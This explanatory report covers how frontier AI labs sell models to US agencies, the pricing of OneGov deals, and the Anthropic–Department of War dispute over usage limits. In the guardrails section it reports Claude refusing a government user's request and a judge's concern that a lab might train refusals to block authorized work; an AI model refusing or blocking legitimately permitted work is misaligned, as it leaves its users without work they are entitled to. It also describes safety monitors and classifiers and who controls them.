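# Competition between frontier AI labs for US government contracts, and how policy disputes affect it

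## How the US government buys AI models

The US government buys its most advanced AI models from frontier labs, the handful of companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. These models can draft text, write code, analyze documents and, when given access to tools, carry out tasks on their own. A federal purchase sets the price and determines which version of a model officials receive, which networks they may run it on, what they may do with it and who can alter it afterwards.

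### Buyers and sellers

The Department of War, also called the Pentagon, buys AI models for the armed forces. President Trump gave the Department of Defense this name by executive order in September 2025, but only Congress can change the name officially, according to Vincent (2026) in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. The department's portal for commercial AI, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. The Pentagon counted over 1.3 million users in the first five months, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*.

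Intelligence agencies buy some of the same models for more secret work. Intelligence and defense agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, according to *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), an August ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Department. Anthropic says the uses include intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations.

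Civilian agencies such as the Treasury or the Department of Veterans Affairs mostly buy through the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing office. GSA runs the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of products and sellers from which any agency can order without starting a procurement from scratch. In August 2025, GSA added Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT to the schedule. Sellers earn nothing from a listing until an agency places an order, but the listing removes much of the work of buying. When GSA added the models, it also said what it wanted from sellers, including models with "freedom from ideological bias".

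Among the sellers, OpenAI makes ChatGPT and offers the military a version called ChatGPT Mil. Google makes Gemini, the first model on GenAI.mil, and runs a large commercial cloud. xAI, now part of the rocket company SpaceX, makes Grok, which joined GenAI.mil on August 31, 2026, the same day as ChatGPT. Anthropic makes Claude and Claude Gov, a separate family of models for national security customers. The Department excluded Anthropic in early 2026 after the company refused to drop two limits on the use of its models. Palantir doesn't train frontier models, but it builds the data software through which officers use other companies' models, including the military's Maven Smart System. Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) supply cloud computing and resell access to models with it.

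### Two routes to a government user

A lab can sign an agreement directly with an agency. For example, in July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025). A ceiling is the most the government may spend under the agreement, so it doesn't show how much a lab has earned.

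The Pentagon's contracts with the four labs call for much closer collaboration than a software subscription would. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages that the outlet obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The labs agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting". They also agreed to brief the Pentagon on the direction of their model development, join tabletop exercises and forecast the risks of their upcoming products. In return, they could receive test datasets for military uses, briefings on operations and threats, and the Department's plans for adopting AI. A later amendment lets OpenAI engineers work inside combatant commands.

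That exchange probably matters more to a lab's position than the money does, because a lab that sees the government's plans can build for them before outsiders know they exist. It also has a drawback for the government. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that labs have a conflict of interest when they assess the risks of what they sell.

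The other way agencies buy a model is as part of another company's product. A prime contractor, which holds the contract with the agency, may build a lab's model into what it delivers. A company that supplies part of the work to the prime contractor is a subcontractor. The military first used Claude in classified work this way, through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Agencies can also use models through cloud computing services they already rent. By mid-2025 the government had approved Microsoft's Azure services containing OpenAI models for its highest classification level, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025). Anthropic had also formed partnerships with cloud providers by then.

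With this second route, the lab may be two or three contracts removed from the people who use its model. Anthropic's limits on military use reached the Department through the terms that Anthropic's platform partners accepted. When a Pentagon official later complained that Anthropic had questioned a use of Claude, he cited the terms of the company's contract with a prime contractor.

When a model reaches the government through another company, it can be unclear what excluding its supplier covers. According to a law firm's summary, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the Justice Department told the California court that one of the two exclusion orders against Anthropic would cover cases where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on a military project. The department said the order would still let a contractor use Claude under a general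 license to write software, even for a national security system. Whether a ban covers a model used for the same government customer can therefore depend on the agreement between the developer and the contractor.

### Security authorizations and classified networks

Whichever route a lab takes, the government has to approve where its model runs. The general approval scheme for cloud services is the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which grades services by how much harm a breach would do. Its strictest grade is "High". A 2014 Pentagon memo, quoted in Microsoft's compliance guidance, makes FedRAMP the minimum standard for every cloud service the Department uses.

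The Department of Defense adds its own requirements and sorts cloud services by impact level. According to Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization*, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) evaluates and authorizes these services. DISA sets out the rules in documents such as its *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025). Compass IT Compliance's *Understanding DoD Impact Levels for Cloud Security* lists four levels, with gaps in the numbering because DISA merged level 3 into level 4. The Pentagon now also refers to a level 7 in its announcements.

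| Impact level | What it covers |
|---|---|
| IL2 | Public or non-critical information |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret |
| IL5 | More sensitive unclassified information, including some on national security systems |
| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret |
| IL7 | Top secret and other highly sensitive national security information |

A service with FedRAMP High authorization needs more controls before DISA will authorize it at IL5. Other military customers can then rely on that authorization. AWS says its own can be reused to shorten the approval of each new system built on its cloud. The first approval is therefore the most expensive, and a supplier that has it can sell to the next office faster than a newcomer can.

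Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok have all cleared IL5, the security level at which GenAI.mil operates, but the portal did not match the products the labs sell to the public. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one US official said that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home could accomplish as much as four hours on government systems, partly because GenAI.mil gave no way to connect the models to other software.

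Moving from IL5 to IL6 is the hard step. Coalfire's *DoD Cloud Computing Impact Level 6* explains that every site holding IL6 data must provide dedicated infrastructure. A provider can build that infrastructure or run its service inside an already authorized cloud, which partly explains why labs reach classified users through partners. Staff and premises also need clearances. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance.

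In late 2024, Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified use, and for a time Claude was the only large language model publicly known to operate in that setting, according to Scientific American. This seems slightly at odds with the approval of OpenAI's models on Azure. The likeliest explanation is that an agency may approve a service long before anyone builds it into daily work, and Claude was the model Palantir had integrated. Even then, Claude's role was limited. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown University, told the magazine that it sat on top of existing software, worked more like a chatbot than an agent acting freely, and had no connection to anything that could launch a weapon.

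As the only lab on those networks, Anthropic had a strong position, but its customer depended on a single supplier. Emil Michael, the under secretary who ran the negotiations with the company, has called the reliance on a single model a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic", since any lab might fall behind its rivals. Five months after GenAI.mil opened, the Department announced agreements for IL6 and IL7 networks with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle. DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight already had authorization to run there. Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models by September 2026. He had reason to make the change sound easy, but if the figure is roughly right, a lab can lose a valuable lead on classified networks within a year.

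### Where a limit on use can sit

A lab can restrict its model through training, monitoring while the model runs, and a usage policy (the contract terms on what a customer may not do). These differ in who can see them and who can remove them, but people who argue about AI "guardrails" often conflate them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described all three for commercial Claude and for Claude Gov. Much of its account relies on a declaration by Anthropic's head of public sector, who has a stake in the dispute, but the government did not rebut the technical parts.

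Limits from training are part of the model and remain wherever it is deployed. Anthropic trains Claude with alignment techniques, which are meant to make a model behave as its makers intend. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the appeals ruling on the second exclusion order, Claude will not help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and Anthropic trains it on a written constitution of principles, such as weighing helpfulness against harm and respecting privacy. A customer who objects to such a limit cannot remove it by changing the contract, and needs someone to supply a model, or a configuration of it, that behaves differently.

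Anthropic monitors commercial Claude with safeguards that detect, in real time, activity the company considers harmful, and in some cases intervene. Claude Gov has a much weaker version that records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the safeguard cannot block a request or change the model's answer.

The usage policy relies only on the customer's promise to follow it. The version that the Department's platform partners had accepted by January 2026 was looser than the commercial policy. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either prohibition and could not directly see how the Department used the model.

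Once Claude is delivered to the Department's systems, Anthropic cannot read prompts there or access, alter or shut down the model. A deployed model stays the same until someone replaces it with a newly trained one. Cloud providers and the Department first test the replacement by giving it prompts that imitate real work and comparing its behavior with that of earlier models and of people. Anthropic answers their questions but does not run or supervise the tests.

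Because monitoring is ineffective and the usage policy is unenforceable, Anthropic now has real influence over what a military user gets only through training, and the two courts disagree about that influence. The D.C. Circuit majority stressed that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate the model's design to block work the Department considered authorized, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. On this view, a lab with strong opinions about how its models are used has a reason to block such work and can do so when it trains the next model.

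The California court attributed one such refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, to the agency's use of the commercial model rather than Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. The court added that the Department decides when a new model goes into service, and that many software vendors could slip unwanted functions into an update. Much therefore depends on whether testing before deployment would catch a refusal that a lab had deliberately trained into a model. The government gave the court no evidence that testing would miss one.

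Labs differ in how they train their models and which terms they accept, so an agency that chooses a supplier also chooses an approach to alignment, even if unintentionally. This raises three questions. The first is how much federal purchases affect a lab's position against its rivals, since the best-known contracts are capped at $200 million but also bring clearances and inside knowledge. The second is how much a single exclusion can do, given that Anthropic told the California court it feared losing billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. The third is whether variety among labs justifies the separate approvals, testing and integration that each additional supplier needs.

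## Becoming an approved supplier: clearances, catalogs and one-dollar prices

A lab can reach government users early by offering its model through an approved partner. To sell directly, it needs a clearance for classified work, an authorization for the kind of data its model will handle, and a contract that agencies can order from. Anthropic's progress through these steps is the best documented because its lawsuit put the dates in the court record.

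### The approvals and how long they took

The facility clearance probably took the longest, at 18 months for Anthropic. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's terms already included its two limits on military use, and the Department did not see them as a national security risk at the time.

In June 2025, GSA and the Department authorized Claude at FedRAMP High and at Impact Levels 4 and 5, which cover sensitive but unclassified data. The Department had already been using Claude Gov through partners' platforms for three months. FedRAMP approval is often slow, so OpenAI and Anthropic both sold through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud while they waited, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*.

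A lab with a Pentagon agreement can still wait a long time for users. In December 2025, officials said that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon join Gemini on GenAI.mil. Vincent reported that ChatGPT and Grok took almost nine months to join and that the dispute over terms kept Claude off the portal altogether. ChatGPT first went through months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

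In July 2025, Anthropic signed a two-year agreement with the Pentagon, worth up to $200 million, to integrate AI across the Pentagon's operations. The full amount, spent evenly, would come to $100 million a year. Four labs had such agreements, so the Pentagon could spend at most $800 million across them.

The listing on the GSA schedule in August 2025 was the step that mattered for civilian agencies. An agency that orders from the schedule must still collect quotes and document that other sellers had a fair opportunity, according to GSA's program page, *OneGov IT*. An agency can also authorize a prime contractor to order at the government's prices when that helps the contractor do its work.

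### Prices of a dollar or less

OneGov is GSA's program for negotiating with each technology company once on behalf of the whole government. Soon after adding the labs to its schedule, GSA announced OneGov deals with them at prices close to zero. OpenAI offered ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency for a year, plus 60 days of unlimited use of its advanced models. Anthropic also charged $1 for up to a year, and opened its offer to Congress and the courts. Google charged 47 cents. xAI charged 42 cents under an 18-month agreement, which GSA called the lowest price and longest duration to date.

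It isn't entirely clear whether the $1 price covered a whole agency or a single user. GSA announced both Claude and ChatGPT at $1 per agency, but its May 2026 price list had ChatGPT at $1 per user, and FedScoop later described Claude's price that way too. The announcements are probably more reliable, since GSA issued them when it made the deals.

The one-year deals for Claude and ChatGPT were due to end on August 10 and August 13, 2026, respectively, but both stayed open until September 30. On August 13, a GSA official said that some companies had already agreed to extend their offers and others were preparing new ones, according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* (2026). After September 30, the two labs' arrangements differed.

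OpenAI moved first, with a deal that lets agencies pay half the normal price from October 1 for the tokens they use (the fragments of text that labs count to measure use of their models). GSA announced that the deal lasts 27 months and has no platform fee or minimum order. It also covers state, local and tribal governments. OpenAI estimated that about 23 million people could now get access (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*).

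Anthropic kept its $1 price for one more month and then agreed to a 40% discount on tokens, again with no minimum (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Its offer had been interrupted when GSA terminated the contract after the President's order against the company, and Claude was still missing from GSA's price list in May. Google has kept its 47-cent price, extending the deal in September and again in November (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

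| Model | First price | First term | Terms in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency | One year | 50% off tokens until December 31, 2028 |
| Claude | $1 per agency | Up to one year | 40% off tokens |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency | One year | $0.47 offer extended to February 28, 2027 |
| Grok | $0.42 per agency | 18 months | First term runs to March 14, 2027 |

### What the discount is worth to one agency

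Under the first deal, an agency with 10,000 employees paid $1 to give all of them ChatGPT for a year. The best available figure for a list price is the license fee of $15 per user per month that OpenAI waives under the new deal. At that rate, the agency would pay 10,000 × $15 × 12, or $1.8 million a year, before any charge for usage.

Under the new terms the license is free, and the bill depends on usage. Suppose that 3,000 employees are heavy users who each use $50 of tokens a month at list price, while the other 7,000 use $5 each. The dollar amounts are assumptions, but the share of heavy users is close to what the Pentagon has seen on GenAI.mil. Usage would cost $185,000 a month at list price, or $2.22 million a year, with heavy users accounting for 81% of it.

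| Terms | Cost per year for 10,000 employees |
|---|---|
| First deal, $1 per agency | $1 |
| First deal, if the price was $1 per user | $10,000 |
| License fee of $15 a month, before usage | $1,800,000 |
| New OpenAI terms, 50% off assumed usage | $1,110,000 |
| New Anthropic terms, 40% off the same usage | $1,332,000 |
| New OpenAI terms, if heavy users double their use | $2,010,000 |

The last row should worry a budget officer most. If 3,000 people come to rely on the model for longer tasks, the agency's bill rises by $900,000 without a new contract. The research firm Gartner has warned that usage pricing makes costs hard to predict because vendors do not make clear how they count and bill tokens. Forrester analyst Tracy Woo made a similar point about small groups of "power users", Wilkinson reported.

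The same arithmetic casts some doubt on GSA's reported savings. GSA credits the AI deals with saving about $1.4 billion while widening access for roughly 3.5 million employees. That is about $400 per employee, more than two years of OpenAI's license fee. GSA didn't explain its method when it announced the figure, but it seems to have valued access at roughly list price for everyone who could log in. That method would credit an agency that got chatbots for a dollar with saving $1.8 million, even if it would never have spent that much on them.

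### Why labs sell below cost

One dollar doesn't cover the computing an agency uses in its first morning. The labs expect to earn the money back in other ways, most obviously by getting users accustomed to their products. Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, argues that the cheap deals create little technical dependence on one product but much behavioral dependence. She said at a webinar in August that she would weep if she had to destroy the Claude account that holds her projects, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026).

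Integrating a model into an agency's work makes the habit of using it harder to break. Anthropic promised technical support to help agencies fit Claude into their work, and xAI promised dedicated engineers. xAI also offered an upgrade path to paid subscriptions with higher usage limits, aligned with FedRAMP and Pentagon security requirements. That upgrade is the obvious next purchase for a customer who starts at 42 cents and wants to use Grok for more sensitive work.

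A government customer can also help a lab sell elsewhere, since the government's use of AI can influence other industries, as Axios (2025) noted. During a year of nearly free use, a lab also learns what agencies do with its model. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, told FedScoop in December 2025 that he expected the labs to base their renewal prices on that usage. He welcomed this because agencies would at least see what they were paying for.

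GSA said it made the temporary offers available because agencies wanted to try the technology before committing to a long procurement. Its officials also described the offers as a route to longer direct contracts, according to Washington Technology's *OneGov’s discounted deals are ‘a first step’ to longer-term contracts, officials say* (2026). By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products, giving about 3.4 million people access. Few private customers could give a lab access to that many potential users with so little sales effort.

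### Lock-in and the rivals outside

Tillipman argued in a March 2026 paper that the government gives up its bargaining power when it has the most. The price looks negligible at first, she argued, but the costs of dependence come later. She pointed out that the government's own procurement rules warn against suppliers who start by selling below cost. "The leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal," she wrote, and she urged agencies to secure good terms while they could still walk away.

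The autumn renewals, a first test of this argument, gave mixed results. She was right that the prices would not last, since the agency in the example goes from paying $1 to paying more than $1 million. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic charged agencies more than the commercial rate at renewal or required a minimum order. Google's 47-cent offer probably helped, because an agency unhappy with its new bills could switch to Google. A GSA official said in Washington Technology's *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B* (2026) that some agencies may also have used OneGov prices to bargain for discounts on their own contracts.

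A percentage discount protects a buyer only if the list price doesn't rise, and a lab also influences how many tokens its model uses for a task, which affects the total cost. Google's low price could end in February and xAI's in March, which would leave agencies with fewer cheap alternatives. Even if an agency rejects the new prices, its staff may keep using AI. In a Thomson Reuters study that FedScoop cited, 27% of government professionals said they used AI tools their organization had not approved.

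GSA rejects the charge of lock-in because agencies remain free to choose and must still follow the normal ordering rules. That is true of the contracts, but it doesn't address Tillipman's point that habit may shape what people want to choose after a year with one product.

Smaller companies are more clearly affected, because a start-up that needs revenue this year can't give its product away to the whole government, while Google or Microsoft can. Microsoft offered its Copilot assistant free for the first year. GSA lists reduced competition and disruption to small businesses among the most common concerns about OneGov. It did not sign its first direct OneGov contract with a small business until October 2026, more than a year after the first AI deals, according to Konkel (2026), *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*.

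GSA wants to deal directly with the companies that make the products, and some resellers fear that this will put them out of business, according to Built In's *Why Are So Many Companies Selling AI Products to the U.S. Government*. The change is incomplete so far. Claude's $1 offer, for example, was available only through the distributor Carahsoft.

### GenAI.mil and USAi

The government also runs two portals that give its staff access to AI models. One of them, USAi, which GSA opened to civilian agencies in August 2025, was free for its first year. GSA now charges agencies a platform fee plus the cost of their usage. Ryan Palmer, GSA's architecture lead for AI, argues that USAi is still worth paying for because GSA does the "boring" work of buying and testing (Bracken, 2026, *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?*). An agency that joins can avoid a months-long security approval process.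 For a lab, a place on the platform replaces many separate approvals with one, but it also makes it easy for agencies to switch to any rival's model that GSA adds.

GenAI.mil is by far the largest prize for which there are figures. At the start of Trump's second term, about 80,000 people in the Department used generative AI, mostly through models the military had built itself. By July 2026, the portal had almost 1.7 million users (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, gave the same total in September and said that about 500,000 of them seemed to use AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*).

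A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly count higher than Mazol's total. A portal can't have more users in one week than it has had in total, so Mazol was probably repeating the July count. On either figure, more than half of the Department's 3 million personnel have tried it.

Google gained the most from this growth. Gemini was the only frontier model on the portal until August 31, so almost everyone in the July count started with it. By April, staff had built 100,000 agents (small assistants for particular tasks) on GenAI.mil, presumably with Gemini. Moving them to ChatGPT or Grok would take at least some rewriting and testing.

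Heavy use also strains computing capacity. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that the shortage "scares me" and that the Department needed models of the right size for each job. If the Department acts on this, some of the routine work may move from the most capable models to cheaper ones, and being first on the portal would then be worth less than one would expect from the number of users.

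### Claude's head start on classified networks

Anthropic had a similar advantage on classified networks, where Claude was available through Palantir. According to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok were still available only on unclassified systems in February 2026. A senior official conceded that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive.

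Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened the company's California lawsuit in March, went further and described Claude as "reportedly" the frontier model that the Department used most widely. Gemini had more than a million users on GenAI.mil within two months of the filing, so the claim probably doesn't hold for the number of people using each model. It may hold for the number of military systems that contained Claude, or for the importance of the work.

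Arriving first helped Anthropic because each part of its position took time to copy. A rival would need its own clearance or a partner that had one, an authorization for secret data, and someone to build its model into the software that officers already used. Military users had also learned what Claude did well and where it failed. As a result, the Department could not simply switch Claude off in February, although it had moved most of its classified work to other models by September.

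The head start also gave the Department a strong reason to bring in competitors. Its talks with OpenAI, Google and xAI about classified work became more urgent as it considered how to replace Claude. Contracts were as big an obstacle as technology. OpenAI told Axios that moving into classified work would require a new or modified agreement, and the Department insisted that any such agreement allow "all lawful use" of the model.

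## Negotiating what the government may do with a model

The Department of War wants its AI suppliers to accept an any-lawful-use clause, which lets the government use a model for every purpose the law allows. A supplier that signs one gives up the right to set further limits through its usage policy, though any limits it has trained into the model remain.

The Department asked for these terms before it had a written policy on them. In fall 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, officials told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

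### The memorandum of January 9, 2026

On January 9, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made the demand a general rule in a memorandum to the Department's senior leaders and commanders (Department of War, 2026). The Department issued two related memoranda the same day, and Hegseth gave a speech on the new agenda three days later, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

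Most of the memorandum is about speed. Hegseth wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". Near the end, he wrote that the Department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the Department buys AI services, whether with a lab or a prime contractor.

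Hegseth offered little argument for the clause. He seems to base it on his broader view that military AI is a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". On that view, a supplier's limits are another obstacle, like a slow security approval.

President Trump gave a fuller reason in June in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which applies to the intelligence agencies as well as the Department. He wrote that the military needs tools it can count on in a conflict, under an unbroken chain of command from elected leaders to the people who carry out the mission. His requirements therefore go further than Hegseth's. Agencies must ensure that no company can block or disable a model they depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law permits,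 with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against the policy. An agency head can grant a waiver for up to a year.

### Who should set the limits

The government's main argument is about democratic authority, since voters can remove a president who misuses force but not the head of an AI company. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The argument applies even if Anthropic's two limits are wise, because if one supplier can rule out a lawful use, another can rule out a different one, and commanders would have to plan around the opinions of several companies.

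The best reply is that any seller may decline to offer a service. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that the Department makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it move to another vendor. He also said Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation. But a refusal to sell has much more force when the buyer has no alternative, and in early 2026 the Department had no other frontier model in regular classified use. The reply is stronger now that the Department has agreements with several suppliers.

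The Department also feared having to ask a vendor's permission during an operation, because an officer under attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone. Emil Michael, its negotiator, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had described such an arrangement on December 4, 2025, in which officials who wanted an exception to one of the two limits would have to call the company in real time.

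The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the limits in its usage policy. Both sides' accounts could be accurate, because Anthropic may have meant exceptions to those limits as flexibility, while the people who would have had to request them saw an approval process. The two sides could in principle have avoided the problem by writing exceptions, such as one for automatic missile defense, into the contract in advance.

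A third argument for the clause is that the law already forbids what Anthropic was worried about. The Fourth Amendment and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act restrict surveillance of Americans, and the Department's Directive 3000.09 sets rules for autonomous weapons. If these are sufficient, a supplier's ban adds only a dispute about who interprets it. Even if the Department would never do what the ban forbids, the company's reading of its own terms would compete with that of government lawyers in borderline cases.

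The government can rewrite some of these rules without Congress because they are its own policy. In his June memorandum, Trump ordered the Department to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and then review it every year.

Anthropic defended its limit on lethal autonomous warfare mainly by arguing that Claude couldn't yet do the job reliably. Amodei told Michael in a January 15 email that the company based its proposals on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and was not second-guessing the Department's expertise in running operations. A developer sees its model fail in many settings that a customer's tests may not cover.

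The Department can reply that it regularly tests weapons and knows the conditions of combat better than Anthropic does. Models also improve quickly, while a ban lasts until the supplier agrees to lift it. Unreliability is therefore a better argument for a temporary limit, with an agreed test for removing it, than for a permanent one. But the Department's tests may not be thorough if officials are under pressure to deploy each new model within a month of its release.

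On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in ways that existing law doesn't address. Much of Americans' protection from government surveillance has come from the cost of paying people to watch them. The government's best reply is that Congress should fix any gap in the law, since a company that fills the gap by contract makes public policy without a mandate. But a contract restricts only that company's product, and Congress can still legislate. The surveillance argument is the harder of the two for the Department to answer, because testing can show whether a model is reliable but can't close a gap in a statute.

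Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". That gives some support to the government's complaint that the company was imposing its own ideology, although a company can set a limit for both moral and technical reasons.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic and the Department exchanged draft contract language from December until March 4, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk. Michael wrote that morning that "we are very close here". The two sides' wording was apparently similar by then, even though they disagreed publicly about the principle.

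OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work on February 27 and published parts of it the next day. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The first two resemble Anthropic's limits. But the contract allows the Department to use the models "for all lawful purposes", and most of the restrictions that follow refer to existing law and policy.

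One sentence in OpenAI's contract bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The company's red line on these weapons has no such condition. If the Department stopped requiring human control for some type of weapon, the red line would still rule out the use, but that sentence might not.

OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes can't loosen it. The published text only partly supports this. The sentence about testing cites the version of Directive 3000.09 dated January 25, 2023, while the sentence about human control refers to law and policy without giving a date. A court might well read the two together, but the difference matters more now that the President has ordered a new version of the directive.

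OpenAI relies at least as much on how its models run. The Department can reach them only through the cloud, so it can't install them on a drone or another device. OpenAI also keeps control of its "safety stack", which includes classifiers that check how people use the model, and its own security-cleared staff stay involved. So OpenAI claims that its agreement has more guardrails than Anthropic's did. It has a point about enforcement, since Anthropic could neither see nor stop the Department's use of Claude.

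OpenAI's safeguards have two weaknesses. Cloud deployment doesn't by itself rule out the use OpenAI wants to prevent, because a model in a data center could still choose targets for a networked weapon. The second weakness arose in June, when Trump's memorandum told agencies to deny suppliers the ability to prevent use. A classifier that can block requests seems to give OpenAI that ability. The Department could perhaps solve this by approving the safeguards, but OpenAI would then lose the "full discretion" over them that it described in February.

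Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in an internal memo that the news site The Information later published. He was writing about a competitor on the day the government cut ties with his own company, so he was not a neutral judge.

OpenAI amended the agreement within days, after widespread criticism of its vague terms. The new text bars the Department from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with "commercially acquired" personal information. The Department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

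The Intercept (2026) called the company's messaging that week "muddled". According to TechRadar, Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, acknowledged that the first version had left "legitimate questions unanswered" about ways AI could enable legal surveillance. Brown thought the new wording dealt with this, but added that public safety shouldn't depend on trusting AI companies or spy agencies.

### Google, xAI and the agreements of May 1

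The Information first reported Google's agreement in late April. It allows the Department to use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon* (2026). The Jerusalem Post carried further details from the report, which Reuters could not verify. The parties reportedly agreed that the system is "not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and "should not" be used for either "without appropriate human oversight and control". They also reportedly agreed that Google has no right to control or veto lawful government decisions.

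"Should not" sounds more like a shared expectation than a prohibition. The sentence could also mean that mass surveillance is acceptable with proper oversight, and the reported wording doesn't define "appropriate" oversight. Google must also help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks, whereas OpenAI says it keeps control of its own. If the report is accurate, Google's terms give the Department more freedom than OpenAI's do, even though both companies say they oppose the same uses.

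Less is known about xAI than about the other labs. Fortune (2026) lists it with OpenAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that have accepted "any lawful purpose" terms. No exceptions in xAI's contract are publicly known.

On May 1, the Department of War announced that eight companies would deploy AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". The Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* calls all eight "frontier artificial intelligence companies", although Oracle and AWS are better known for their cloud services and Nvidia for its chips. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the first announcement named seven companies and that the Department added Oracle a few hours later. Oracle (2026) described its own agreement as "for lawful use".

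These phrases don't show that all eight companies accepted identical terms. OpenAI, one of the eight, had negotiated specific restrictions two months earlier. Either the announcement summarized contracts that differ in their details, or the May agreement replaced OpenAI's earlier terms, which seems less likely. The promise may also mean less for a company that mainly hosts other firms' models. AWS can agree not to restrict the Department's use of its servers, but that wouldn't necessarily cancel the terms of a lab whose model runs on them.

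DefenseScoop reported that Michael told CNBC the Department wanted both open-source and proprietary models. The government can run its own copy of an open-source model without continuing help from the company that made it. The company could still write limits into the license but would have little chance of enforcing them.

Much of this remains secret. OpenAI has published only parts of its contract, and the full details of Google's are classified, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*. The Department's announcement of the eight agreements didn't include their detailed terms. Hegseth's January memorandum has a classified annex, and Trump ordered another for the June memorandum. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the companies accepted equivalent terms, or what happens when a company thinks the Department has broken them. OpenAI says it could terminate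 its contract in that case. Anthropic's negotiating position is easier to examine than its competitors' because its emails with Michael became evidence in court.

### Conditions on what models say

The government also sets conditions on the models' answers. In July 2025, Trump signed an executive order to stop agencies from buying models that incorporate "ideological biases or social agendas", according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). In December, the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, issued guidance that requires suppliers to document and disclose more about their models and tells agencies to revise their procurement policies.

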